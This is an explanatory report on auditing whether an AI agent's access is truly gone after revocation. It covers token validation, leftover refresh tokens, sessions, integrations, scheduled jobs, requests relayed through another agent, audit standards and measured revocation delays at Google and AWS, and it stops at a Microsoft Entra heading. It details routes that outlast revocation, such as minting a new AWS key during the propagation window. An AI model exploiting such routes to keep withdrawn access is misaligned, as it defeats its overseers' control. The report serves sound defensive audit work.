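# Verifying that an AI agent cannot reach a resource when old credentials, sessions or integrations may still work

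## What it means to say that an agent has no access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, such as querying a database, sending an email or changing a file in a code repository. Most of these actions require credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that a service uses to identify a caller and decide what it may do. An organisation may want to end that access because a project has finished, a key has leaked or the agent has done something nobody wanted. Revocation means withdrawing a credential, or the approval behind it, before it expires. It can leave residual access, which is access that still works after someone has decided or recorded that it had ended. To rule out residual access, an auditor has to check more than the one credential that was revoked.

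In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a support agent that reads the customer database to answer questions about orders. The agent reaches the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An MCP server offers the model tools, here one that looks up a customer, and carries out the model's calls. On a Friday, an administrator revokes the agent's access token and closes the ticket with the note "agent no longer has access to customer data". On Monday, an auditor reads the ticket and has to decide whether the note is true.

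### The claim

The note is too vague to check. South (2025) writes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that a service must decide for every request whether this agent may perform this action, for this person or organisation, at this time. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) break a tool call down further, into the chain of people and programs behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of the permission, the time, and the evidence an auditor could later use.

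Both versions concern permission, but after a revocation the auditor cares about ability, which depends on what the agent holds. The claim to check is therefore that the agent cannot perform a specific action on a specific resource, at a specific time, given what it holds and can obtain. For the shop, the action might be reading rows but not deleting them, and the resource might or might not include last night's backup of the customer table, but the ticket doesn't specify either.

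The words "can obtain" do a lot of work. Start with everything that the agent holds: tokens, passwords, open connections. Add whatever it can get by using those things, such as a fresh token in exchange for an old one, or a password in a file that it can open. Then do the same with the additions, and go on until nothing new turns up. Every route from that collection to the customer table is a possible access path, meaning a chain of credentials, permissions, network routes or intermediaries by which the agent can act on the resource. Write *P* for the set of possible paths at time *t*. Then:

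- The agent has access at *t* if at least one path in *P* works at *t*.
- The agent has no access at *t* if every path in *P* fails at *t*.

A single example establishes access. Its absence is a statement about all the paths, including any that nobody has thought of.

### How a service checks a request

The shop's MCP server relies on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one application access to data that another holds. Hardt (2012) explains in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that owners used to share their passwords with outside applications, so they could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all of them. Under OAuth, each application gets its own credentials.

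In the shop, the data manager approves the agent. This approval is a grant, a standing authorization that lets an application obtain new tokens. The agent's software presents the grant to an authorization server, or issuer, which sends back an access token, a usually short-lived credential that a service accepts as proof of permission. The issuer may also send a longer-lasting refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without another login. The software attaches the access token to its requests, and the MCP server checks the token before acting on them.

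Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets the rules for that check. The client must send the token with every web request, and the server must validate it, which includes checking that the token was issued for this particular server. The server returns error code 401 for an invalid or expired token and 403 for a token with too little permission for the operation. These rules apply only to servers that support authorization, which the protocol leaves optional, and they are meant for servers reached over the web. A server that runs on the agent's own machine and communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from the machine's environment instead. The auditor therefore has to find out which arrangement the shop uses before concluding anything from a revoked token.

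A second check takes place when the MCP server, having accepted the agent's request, sends its own request to the database. South observes that MCP had not fully standardised this step and that it often depended on custom code. Suppose the shop's MCP server logs in to the database with its own password. The database then has no entry for the support agent, before or after Friday, so a search of its user list would find nothing to remove.

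### Why some tokens outlive their revocation

How quickly a revoked access token stops working depends on how the service validates it. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, contrast two designs. A self-contained token carries all the information the service needs to validate it locally, typically with the issuer's digital signature. The other kind of token only refers to a record at the issuer, which the service has to look up each time a client presents the token.

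Suppose the issuer created the support agent's token at 16:50 with a lifetime of one hour, and the administrator revoked it at 17:00. If the MCP server validates the token locally, it finds a genuine signature and an expiry time of 17:50, and keeps serving customer records for another fifty minutes. The server is working correctly, but the token's contents were fixed at 16:50, so checking them can't reveal that it was revoked at 17:00. Only a check with the issuer can detect the revocation on the next request.

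The revocation window is the time between the withdrawal of a credential and the last request that a service accepts with it. For a locally validated token, the window can last for the token's remaining lifetime. Lookups can bring it close to zero, but the issuer's servers may not all receive a revocation at the same moment, and services often cache the issuer's replies. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the standard for such lookups, allows this caching and warns that a revoked token can still work while the service relies on a cached reply. If the service caches replies for *c* minutes and the token has *r* minutes left before it expires, the cache can keep the window open for the smaller of *c* and *r*. With a five-minute cache, the shop's agent could read records until 17:05.

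Services choose local validation mostly for speed. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal for agent credentials, compares the extra network step of an online check with using tokens that last perhaps five minutes and need constant renewal. Short lifetimes limit the damage without any lookup, but a revoked token may still work for up to five minutes, and software can make hundreds of requests in a few seconds. A service can also keep self-contained tokens and act on separate revocation notices from the issuer, so that it doesn't depend on the token alone. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention this option, though no standard for it existed when they wrote. South describes the newer Shared Signals Framework, which passes on security events in near real time.

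### Six ways past the administrator

Even an instant revocation ends only the credential to which it applies. The support agent may have others.

Months ago, an engineer pasted the database password into a configuration file to test something, and the agent can open that file. The password is a static key, so it works for anyone who has a copy, and cancelling an OAuth token does not disable it. Surapani and colleagues note that a service that accepts a static key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program using the same key, and they describe the revocation of such keys as manual and irregular.

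The refresh token is more likely to still work, because the software uses it routinely. According to Lodderstedt and colleagues, when a client revokes a refresh token, an issuer that can revoke access tokens should also cancel all those based on the same grant. When a client revokes an access token, the issuer may, but need not, cancel the refresh token. The shop's administrator revoked the access token, so unless the issuer also cancelled the refresh token, the agent's software can use it to get a new access token at 17:01. The auditor will not find the refresh token in the MCP server's traffic because, as Hardt specifies, clients send refresh tokens only to the issuer. *Global Token Revocation*, a draft by Parecki (2026), would let a security tool ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's existing tokens in a single request. That would help with forgotten tokens from that issuer, but would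 not affect the password in the configuration file.

An agent may also still have access through a session, which is a service's record, or a client's stored proof, that someone has already logged in. On Thursday the support agent used a web browser to log in to the shop's administration site, where staff can view customer records. The site may continue to accept that login for days. South points out that agents that work through a screen bypass the controls that services place on their programming interfaces, and that their actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's own. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol. This eliminates one place where a stale login could persist, but it doesn't affect the cookie in the agent's browser.

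The shop also uses a help-desk product from another company, and the support agent can search it. The product has an integration with the customer database, meaning that it holds its own credentials to the shop's data. OAuth gives each application separate credentials so that an owner can withdraw one without affecting the others. When the administrator withdrew the agent's credential, the help-desk product therefore kept its access, and the agent may still be able to reach customer data through it.

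An agent may already have set work in motion before its access is revoked. On Thursday it scheduled an export of the customer table to a shared folder for two o'clock on Saturday morning. If the scheduler checked the token when it accepted the job and does not check again, the export will run nine hours after the revocation. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes how a token may have been used to authenticate a durable job, or to approve the preparation of a change that the system later completes without checking the token. The token may also have been used to obtain another. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a study of how language agents keep track of revocable permissions, notes that the standard for exchanging one OAuth token for another does not require a lasting link between the two. Without a link, an issuer that cancels the old token has no record showing that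 it should also cancel the new one. Some systems do keep such links. In Vault, HashiCorp's product for managing secrets, revoking a parent token normally revokes its children, but Vault also has "orphan" tokens, which have no parent and so are not revoked this way.

Last, the support agent can ask another agent for the data. The shop has a second agent that writes weekly sales reports and is allowed to read the customer table. If the support agent asks it for a customer's address and it replies with the address, the support agent has obtained the data without presenting any credential to the database.

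These six can also combine, and approvals can overlap. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one scheme in which a shared agent authorised independently by two managers keeps its access until both authorisations have ended.

### Direct and indirect access, on paper and in practice

With the copied password, the support agent has direct access because it presents a credential to the database. Through the reporting agent it has indirect access, because an intermediary uses its own credentials on the support agent's behalf. Security researchers have long called a version of this the confused deputy problem, which Surapani and colleagues describe as an intermediary acting with authority that the original requester may not legitimately have for that operation. The database's log will accurately record the reporting agent's access, but to learn who wanted the address,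 the auditor needs the messages between the two agents, or a rule in the reporting agent's software about whose requests it may serve. The auditor has to know both what an intermediary has permission to do and what it will do when asked.

The MCP server is also an intermediary, so the support agent's access to the database was indirect from the start. The shop could delete the agent from every permission list in the database system, and the agent would still have that access as long as the MCP server kept accepting its calls.

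Permission on paper, which is what the recorded policies and grants allow, can differ from access in practice, which is what happens when a request arrives. At 17:30 on Friday the support agent has no permission on paper, but with local validation it can still read the table. The opposite occurs when a firewall blocks an agent that every policy still lists as permitted. That agent looks safely cut off until someone changes the firewall for an unrelated reason. The gap can also arise without any old credentials, sessions or integrations. Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. For example, if the user asked the agent to look up one order and it tries to read a thousand, it lacks that authority, but a server that checks only the token will return them all.

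South also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from de-provisioning it, which means removing its identity and everything attached to it. An agent whose credentials are gone may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other services, which South regards as a dormant threat. In the shop's case, the auditor could truthfully report on Monday that the agent cannot read the database with the credentials it has. But if its registration still lets it obtain new ones on Tuesday, the claim that it has no access, as defined above, is false.

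### What a success proves and what a refusal proves

The auditor's most obvious check is to send an access probe, a test request that shows whether a given credential or route still works. Suppose she sends one with the support agent's old token and gets back a current customer record. If the record came from the live database and not from a copy that a server had stored earlier, at least one path still works and the ticket is wrong. She can conclude this without knowing how the whole system works.

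If she gets an error instead, she has learned only that one path failed at one moment. A 401 may mean that the access token has expired, in which case the refresh token can be used to get a new one within a second. A 403 may mean that the token is still valid but lacks the necessary permissions. The Model Context Protocol says that client software acting for a user should normally respond to this kind of 403 by requesting a token with wider permissions, so the agent may still gain access after being refused. If the server was down, the error has nothing to do with the revocation. The probe is more informative if the auditor knows that the same request succeeded before Friday, since she can then at least rule out a badly formed test.

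Querying the issuer does not remove the ambiguity. Under the lookup standard by Richer, the issuer reports a token as inactive if it has been revoked, if it never existed on that server, or if the caller has no right to ask about it. The issuer should not give the reason, because that would disclose its internal state. A revocation receipt is even weaker evidence, because Lodderstedt and colleagues have the issuer return the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for one that was invalid to begin with. This is sensible for a client that only needs the token not to work, but an administrator who drops a character while copying the token into the request will receive a confirmation while the real token remains valid.

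If the shop knew of every possible path, and probes of all of them failed at around the same time, the refusals would be good evidence that the agent had no access at that time. But the probes cannot show that the list of paths is complete. The list usually comes from a credential inventory, which records an organisation's known keys, tokens, accounts and grants. Surapani and colleagues warn that these inventories miss "shadow agents", which are unregistered scripts and assistants that run on shared keys or on permissions borrowed from an employee. They recommend also recording which tools each agent can call, which other agents it can create and who is responsible for it. For the shop, such a record might have turned up the reporting agent, but it would probably have missed the password in the configuration file.

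An auditor can draw on four kinds of evidence. Records, such as inventories, tickets and revocation receipts, document what people decided and what they knew about. Access probes test how the live system behaves, one path at a time. A permission map uses recorded policies and grants to model which identities may do what to which resources. It can cover a very large number of paths at once, but only those included in the model. Logs of effects record the changes an agent makes in outside systems, such as a written file or a new database row. They can reveal a path that nobody had listed, but only after the agent has used it, and an agent that only reads customer records may make no such change.

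## An ordinary access audit, applied to AI agents

Companies checked whether former users still had access long before they used AI agents. They usually compare a list of people who have left with a list of working accounts, and ask about anyone on both. This works fairly well for employees because the personnel office records departures for other purposes, such as stopping pay. Agents aren't on the payroll, so the auditor may find no independent record of when a company retired one, or even that it existed.

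Suppose the online shop stores its customers' card numbers and also handles orders for several smaller shops. It then faces two kinds of audit. The card industry requires an assessment under its security standard, PCI DSS. The smaller shops ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls.

### What the standards require

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* applies to companies that store, process or transmit card data. The council published version 4.0.1 in June 2024. That version was still current in June 2026, when the council invited comments on it, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

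Several of the rules treat user accounts, which people use, differently from application and system accounts, which software uses. An agent would normally have an application or system account.

| Subject | User accounts | Application and system accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ending access | Revoke a terminated user's access immediately (8.2.5) | No rule of their own |
| Idle accounts | Remove or disable within 90 days of inactivity (8.2.6) | No rule of their own |
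| Access review | At least every six months (7.2.4) | As often as the company's own risk analysis specifies (7.2.5.1) |
| Stored passwords | Covered by the general password rules (8.3) | Keep out of scripts, configuration files and custom code if a person could log in with them (8.6.2); change periodically and after suspected compromise (8.6.3) |

The council defines "immediately" as without delay, in real time or near real time. Whether that deadline applies to an agent is debatable. Under a note to Requirement 8, its rules cover system and application accounts unless an individual requirement exempts them. The rule on password length does exempt them, but the rules on terminated users and idle accounts do not, which suggests that the shop must cut off a retired agent at once. However, both rules refer to users, the guidance on the first discusses employees and outside suppliers who have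 left, and the rule on six-monthly reviews distinguishes user accounts from application accounts. If the two rules therefore cover only people, a retired agent's account could stay open until the next review, on a date that the shop chooses. The text better supports the first reading, but the auditor should settle the question with the shop before she starts testing.

SOC 2 leaves more to the company. The accountant judges the company's controls against the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). One criterion, CC6.2, requires a company to remove a user's credentials once the user is no longer authorised, but sets no deadline. The company designs its own controls, which should give "reasonable assurance" that it will meet its objectives, a demanding standard but not a guarantee. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services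 Criteria* lists the current edition as the 2017 text with "points of focus" from 2022, which are notes on what each criterion may involve. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), the revised notes encourage companies to consider every type of access, including system and service accounts. The accountant may therefore well look at the agent's account, but will apply the shop's own deadline, so if its policy allows five working days, removal on the fourth day passes.

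The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its catalogue of security controls. One control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts*, requires organisations to disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone, violate policy or have been inactive. Each organisation sets the time limits. The federal requirements for cloud services that sell to the US government, as copied at myctrl.tools, have the provider choose the limit for accounts that do not belong to people. In all these schemes, the company under audit sets at least one of the deadlines that apply to its agents.

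### Examining, interviewing and testing

NIST also publishes procedures for checking such controls, in Special Publication 800-53A. The procedures are meant to verify that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired results (NIST, 2022). An assessor examines documents, settings and records, interviews the people responsible, and tests a mechanism by operating it and comparing what it does with what it should do.

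An assessment template by AT&T (2018) applies the first two to account management. The assessor examines lists of active accounts, recently disabled accounts and employees who recently left, and system records of each user's last login, then interviews the staff who manage the accounts.

The PCI council's methods are to examine, observe and interview. Observing includes watching a system respond to input, so an assessor could watch an administrator try a revoked credential, but the procedure for terminated users does not call for this. Instead, the assessor looks up who has left, checks the current access lists, and asks staff whether physical items such as smart cards have been returned or deactivated. None of these steps would reveal an unexpired token held by an agent's software.

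The stated objective of the same requirement is stronger: "The accounts of terminated users cannot be used." A company may choose its own way to meet the objective, and the assessor then has to devise suitable tests. There is a good case for including an access probe, because an access list cannot show whether a service still accepts an old token. Microsoft's advice on meeting this requirement with its identity service lists disabling an account and revoking its tokens as separate steps.

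### Auditing one retired agent

Suppose the shop retired its support agent for good on Friday 6 March 2026, and the auditor arrives in September.

She first asks for every account that the shop removed in the past twelve months. The ticket system lists 240, of which 228 belonged to people and 12 to agents. She can check the people against the personnel office's list of leavers. For the agents, she has to look for traces that exist whether or not anyone opened a ticket, such as a registration at the authorization server or model usage charges that suddenly stop. If she finds a retired agent that is not among the 12, the list is incomplete.

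Next she decides which entries to check. PCI DSS allows assessors to sample, but the council encourages them to test everything if they can automate the work. A script could look up 240 accounts in one identity system within minutes. If she does sample, she must select the items herself from the complete population, without influence from the shop, and choose different ones each year.

If she drew 25 of the 240 entries at random, there would be about a 26% chance of including none of the 12 agents, which would leave the audit with no evidence about them. The council also requires a sample to cover each type of process in use, and the shop probably retires agents differently from employees. She therefore checks all 12 agents and draws 25 of the 228 people.

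For the support agent, she compares the removal time on the ticket, 17:00 on Friday, with the identity system's change history. The history shows that an administrator disabled the account at 09:12 on Monday, more than 64 hours later. If the PCI rule on terminated users covers agents, this is a failure. The same delay passes under a SOC 2 policy that allows five working days. The change history is better evidence than the ticket because someone typed the ticket's time by hand. It can also show whether anyone re-enabled the account between March and September, which can't be determined from the account's current status.

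Besides the account, she checks whether the authorization server still has the agent's registration or an unexpired refresh token, and whether the MCP server still accepts the agent as a client. The database password in the configuration file also matters. PCI DSS forbids keeping it there if a person could also log in with it. But the standard requires a new password only periodically and after a suspected or confirmed compromise, and the council's guidance suggests changing it at least once a year. It doesn't specifically require a change when an agent that could read the password is retired. Unless the shop treats the retirement as a suspected compromise, the password could keep working for months after every record shows the agent as gone.

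Last, she looks for later use. She searches the database log for the support agent's name and finds nothing after 6 March. This is weak evidence that the agent stopped, because its queries ran under the MCP server's login. She can test the search by running it for February, when the agent was answering questions every day. If it finds nothing for February either, it can't show whether the agent used the database after 6 March. The MCP server's own log is a better source, because it shows the agent's calls in February and so should also show any later ones, for as long as the shop keeps its logs. Even this search would miss the scheduled customer export if the scheduler ran it under a separate account. To find that, she would have to look for a new file in the shared folder.

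So far she has only examined records. To test the removal, she would present the agent's old credentials and see whether the services refuse them. If the administrator has deleted the shop's copies, as a careful one would, she can watch the next retirement instead. She confirms that the agent can read a record, watches the administrator remove its access, and has someone repeat the request immediately and then at intervals until the last token should have expired. This tests the shop's current procedure and cannot establish what happened in March, but it would reveal a token that still works after its account is removed, which comparing lists cannot do.

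### What a clean sample shows

Suppose all 25 people in the sample pass. If a share *p* of the listed removals had failed, a randomly chosen removal would pass with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them would all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time. She sets (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

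*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a sample contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 11.3% for 25 items and 4.9% for 60. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 items. If a sample of 25 from a list of 228 people contains no failures, up to about two dozen people on the list could still have kept their access. This calculation slightly overstates the bound for a list this short because it assumes the list is much longer than the sample.

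The PCI Security Standards Council requires a sample large enough to give the assessor assurance, and a larger one where a company has no standard process, but it prescribes no formula for the size. It rules out a sample of one unless the population has only one item or the assessor has confirmed that an automated control is working. Two clean items would meet that minimum, but the upper bound on the failure rate would be 78%, so an auditor's report should give the sample size with the result.

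She checked all 12 agents, so her results for them have no sampling error. How the shop will handle the next agent is still uncertain. Even if all 12 had passed and the shop had retired each in the same way, the upper bound on the failure rate of that process would be 22%.

The calculation also assumes that the check detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, a clean sample of 25 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22.6%, twice the original bound. In general, the auditor divides the bound by the share of failures that her check detects. Checking the access list, for example, may detect almost no cases in which a refresh token still works after an administrator has disabled the account. A clean sample of any size then puts no useful limit on the rate of such failures.

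The bound also doesn't apply to accounts missing from the list. She sampled only from the list, so an agent that the shop retired without a ticket could not have been selected. Even if she checked all 240 entries, she would learn the exact failure rate only for listed removals.

The auditor cannot assume that the missing agents resemble the listed ones, either. At this shop, the ticket prompts an administrator to disable the account, so an agent without a ticket is more likely than a listed one to still have access. Suppose a random sample of 60 has no failures, which limits failures among the 240 listed removals to 4.9%, or about 12. If the list omits another 20 retired agents, and all 20 kept their access, the total could be 32 failures out of 260, or 12%. The auditor doesn't know how many agents are missing, so she cannot calculate an upper bound for the whole shop.

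### Agents that nobody has removed

An audit that starts from removals also misses agents that fell out of use without anyone deciding to retire them. Arrakis Security looked for such agents among thousands in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Help Net Security, October 2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180. So the share idle for more than 90 days, the PCI limit for user accounts, is between those two figures.

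Some of these agents are still in use but run only monthly or quarterly, and a working quarterly agent can easily go 60 days without a run. The 180-day figure avoids counting such agents as abandoned. The last run is also an imperfect measure of whether an account is idle, because another program may be using the same credentials.

About a quarter of the dormant agents could still be started from outside the company through an unsigned webhook. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when it receives a request, and an unsigned one doesn't check for a cryptographic signature showing who sent the request. If that quarter applies to the 76% of enabled agents that were dormant, about one enabled agent in five was both dormant and open to outsiders. Someone who knows the address can make such an agent act with its stored credentials, without having any of their own. When the shop retires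 an agent, the auditor should therefore check its triggers as well as its account.

Arrakis has a commercial reason to publish alarming numbers, and the companies that hired it may differ from other companies. But its figures come from recorded runs rather than people's impressions.

Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents, found that 65.4% of "agentic" chatbots, meaning those with access to tools or data, had never been used but still had live credentials. Its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, discusses the results in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. The percentage does not measure what the chatbots could reach, so an abandoned experiment with access to a single test file counts the same as one connected to a customer database. Apelblat also reports that 51% of these chatbots' external actions relied on hard-coded credentials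 instead of OAuth.

A check for idle accounts can miss the account of a chatbot that nobody has used. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is an "inactive user account"* (2022) defines an inactive account as one that has gone unused for over 90 days. An auditor who searches for accounts whose last login was more than 90 days ago may miss an account with no logins, because it has no date to compare. To find such accounts, she also needs to search by creation date.

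In late May and early June 2026, 1Password, which sells software for managing passwords and other credentials, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies. It did not inspect their systems, so the results depend on what respondents knew and were willing to admit. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 40% of the developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets, which continued after a task ended. That may be reasonable for an agent that has another task the next morning. 1Password is also developing a product that ties each credential to a specific agent and to the person who authorised it, so it benefits if companies see persistent access as a problem. One network administrator described a difficulty that would also affect the search for later use. Tracing the cause of an outage took a long time because the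 company had almost no audit trail for non-human accounts.

These percentages mostly describe access that nobody had tried to revoke, so a list of removals would not include it. None of them measures how often revocation fails.

The periodic access review is better suited to finding these agents, because it starts from the accounts that exist. PCI DSS requires the company to confirm that each application and system account's access still suits its function, correct any access that doesn't, and have management acknowledge the result. Someone therefore has to know what each agent is for. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says that nothing gets removed when an agent falls out of use "because in most companies nobody owns it". If an agent has no owner, the reviewer has nobody to ask and may approve its access because removing it could break something.

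A review can also miss agents. Apelblat points out that a chatbot's access often sits in its tool settings, and that people grant it while setting up the chatbot, outside the normal review process. The shop's auditor would have to ask for an export of those settings as well as the list of accounts. For each credential in the export, she could then ask who is responsible for it, when the agent last used it and what would stop working without it.

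### NIST's work on agent identity in 2026

The audit rules above cover accounts in general. NIST addressed AI agents specifically in February 2026, when its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a project that would show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents and eventually produce a practical guide. It is a draft published for advice and imposes no requirements. The first phase would cover agents inside companies but not external agents from untrusted sources.

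Booth and colleagues ask how to manage agents' keys, including how to issue, update and revoke them. They also suggest SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across several systems, as a possible way to create, update and revoke agent identities, but note that it does not itself provide authentication or authorization. A company that used SCIM to delete an agent's identity everywhere would therefore still have to check whether each service had stopped accepting the agent's tokens.

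The comment period ran until 2 April. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session planned for 10 November. The session is to cover that feedback and NIST's next steps.

The concept paper asks how companies could keep tamper-proof, verifiable logs of what agents do, which would help an auditor look for activity after an agent's access should have ended. It also asks how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action, but such a proof would cover only that action. It does not ask for proof that a company has removed an agent's access.

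## Deleted Google keys and disabled Microsoft accounts

After watching a removal, an auditor has to decide how many times to repeat the agent's request and when to stop. That depends on how quickly the removal reaches every server that could still accept the credential. Researchers have measured delays at Google, Amazon and Microsoft ranging from a few seconds to more than twenty minutes. The wait can be much longer where a token stays valid until it expires.

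### Aikido's experiment with deleted keys

Suppose the shop's support agent also sends customers' photographs of damaged goods to Gemini, Google's family of AI models. It attaches a static Google API key to its requests. When the administrator deletes the key, Google's console shows the message "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests" and removes the key from view.

Leon reports in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* that this message is wrong. His team at Aikido, a security company, ran ten trials over two days, and Aikido published the results on 21 May 2026, according to PPC Land. In each trial the team created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response. The revocation window ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of around 16. The team spot-checked the result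 a few weeks later to rule out a temporary network fault.

The share of successful requests varied widely. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Even at 5%, a program making four requests a second would still succeed about 12 times a minute.

Leon attributes the delay to eventual consistency, meaning that a change takes time to reach all of Google's servers. Some servers reject the key within seconds while others still accept it, and the caller cannot control which server handles a request. If the project has Gemini enabled, someone with the deleted key could download uploaded files and cached conversations during this period. The team saw the same delay with keys for Google's mapping service and its BigQuery database.

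The first ten trials ran from a home internet connection on the US East Coast. To see whether location mattered, the team ran five more, sending requests in parallel from rented machines in three Google regions. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from the eastern US succeeded, compared with 60% from western Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia. Over the full window, the median success rate was 22% from Asia and about 49% from each of the other two regions. Leon can't explain the difference from outside Google, and he warns that requests from a machine in Singapore don't necessarily go to a server there.

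Two other kinds of Google credential stopped working much sooner. A newer type of Gemini key took about one minute, and a service account key, which identifies a program's own account, took about five seconds. Leon gives one approximate figure for each and does not say how many trials it is based on. The contrast still supports his argument that Google could revoke ordinary API keys faster, since the quicker types also run on Google's worldwide infrastructure.

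The delay also undermines the common safeguard of giving a program a new key for each task and deleting it afterwards. An ordinary Google API key created for a five-minute task could work for 28 minutes in total.

Aikido reported the delay to Google, which closed the report as "won't fix". As Leon understands it, Google regards the delay as a known property of the system, not a security issue. Google documents that its permissions service is eventually consistent, but Leon found no such statement for API keys. The console's message is untrue, though the delay may well be a reasonable engineering choice. The administrator can't speed up the deletion or confirm that it has finished.

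A deleted key could keep working for longer than 23 minutes. The team kept its request rate low to avoid burdening Google's infrastructure, and Leon says he cannot tell whether a higher rate would have found a longer window. The team also ran only ten trials. If an eleventh deletion behaved like the first ten, each of the eleven would be equally likely to have the longest window, so the new one would have a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of exceeding the previous maximum. Aikido sells security products, and Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports the findings without describing any independent test. But the method is simple enough for the shop to repeat with its own key.

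The Google console's graph of traffic by credential showed the requests that succeeded with the deleted key during the window. It grouped rejected requests under the label "apikey:UNKNOWN", together with attempts to use any other deleted key. An auditor who sees activity under that label therefore can't tell whether the support agent is still trying its old key or some forgotten program is trying another deleted key.

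Google also retains deleted keys for 30 days, during which a single command can restore one, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud services api-keys undelete*. A key that failed every probe could therefore work again later.

### How many refusals are enough

The auditor can't inspect Google's servers, so she must infer their state from her probes. As with the sampling of past removals, if the servers still accept a share *p* of requests, *n* independent probes all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

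If the servers still accept 5% of requests made with the deleted key, an auditor who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only errors (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60) and wrongly concluding that the key no longer works. She needs 59 attempts to reduce that chance to below 5%, and 90 to reduce it to below 1%. If the servers accept only 1% of requests, she needs 299 attempts to get below 5%.

At four requests a second, 299 probes take about 75 seconds. The formula treats *p* as constant, but in Aikido's trials it changed from minute to minute, so a run of refusals is evidence only about the period in which she sent the probes.

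The formula also assumes that the probes are independent, meaning that each has its own chance of reaching a server that still accepts the key. This assumption fails if routing sends the probes to the same few servers, as may happen when a provider's network sends all requests from one address, or all requests on one open connection, to the same server or group of servers. If every probe reaches a single server and 5% of servers still accept the key, there is a 95% chance that all the probes fail, however many she sends. If 59 probes reach only six different servers, chosen at random, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^6, or about 74%, instead of the 5% that she calculated.

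Leon's team chose its request rate partly to reach as many servers as possible, but couldn't check how many it reached. The regional trials show how much a request's origin can matter. At the first-minute rates in the trial above, and assuming independence, three requests in a row would be refused 31% of the time from Southeast Asia and 0.6% of the time from the eastern US. The auditor can reduce the problem by opening a new connection for each probe and sending probes from several regions, but she still won't know how many servers she has tested.

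Stopping at the first refusal is a related mistake. If servers accept 79% of requests, the first refusal comes on average at about the fifth request. A tester who sends one request every ten seconds and stops there would record that the key worked for well under a minute, when it might work for another twenty minutes.

### How a deleted key can leave a new one behind

Waiting until the window has surely closed is not enough for the auditor, as research on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows. AWS keeps its users, keys and permissions in a service called Identity and Access Management (IAM). Agavriloae found in *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* that IAM changes take about four seconds to take effect, although the administrator's screen shows them immediately.

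If a deleted key keeps working for four seconds, a program with the right permissions has time to use it to create a new key. Suppose an administrator deletes an agent's AWS key at 17:00:00. At 17:00:02, a server that has not yet received the deletion accepts the old key and creates another one. By 17:00:04, the old key has stopped working everywhere. An auditor who tests the old key from three continents at 17:30 is correctly refused every time, while the agent continues to work with the new key. Waiting longer will not disable the new key, because the deletion applied only to the old one.

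This can happen without an attack if a script that replaces keys on a schedule runs during those four seconds by coincidence.

AWS has since blocked the use of deleted keys to create new ones. Agavriloae reported that other changes, including those to policies, group membership and roles, still took effect late. After an administrator restricted an identity's permissions, the identity could therefore keep using its old ones for a few seconds. If those let it edit policies, it could remove the restriction.

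Agavriloae recommends first blocking the identity with a service control policy, a rule that applies across an organisation's AWS accounts, and only then deleting its keys. He says the rule takes effect immediately, but AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns that changes in IAM and other AWS services take time to become visible everywhere and that cached data can prolong the delay. The policy is still useful if it takes effect a few seconds late, because someone who controls only the blocked identity cannot edit it, so it will remain in place.

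AWS also advises customers to verify that a change has spread before they rely on it, but gives no maximum time. The four-second figure is one researcher's estimate, not a guarantee. Whatever the delay, the auditor should list the keys, accounts and permissions before the revocation and again once the change has spread, and explain anything that appeared or changed in between. For each new credential, she also has to work out what else it could have been used to create.

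### Disabling an account in Microsoft Entra

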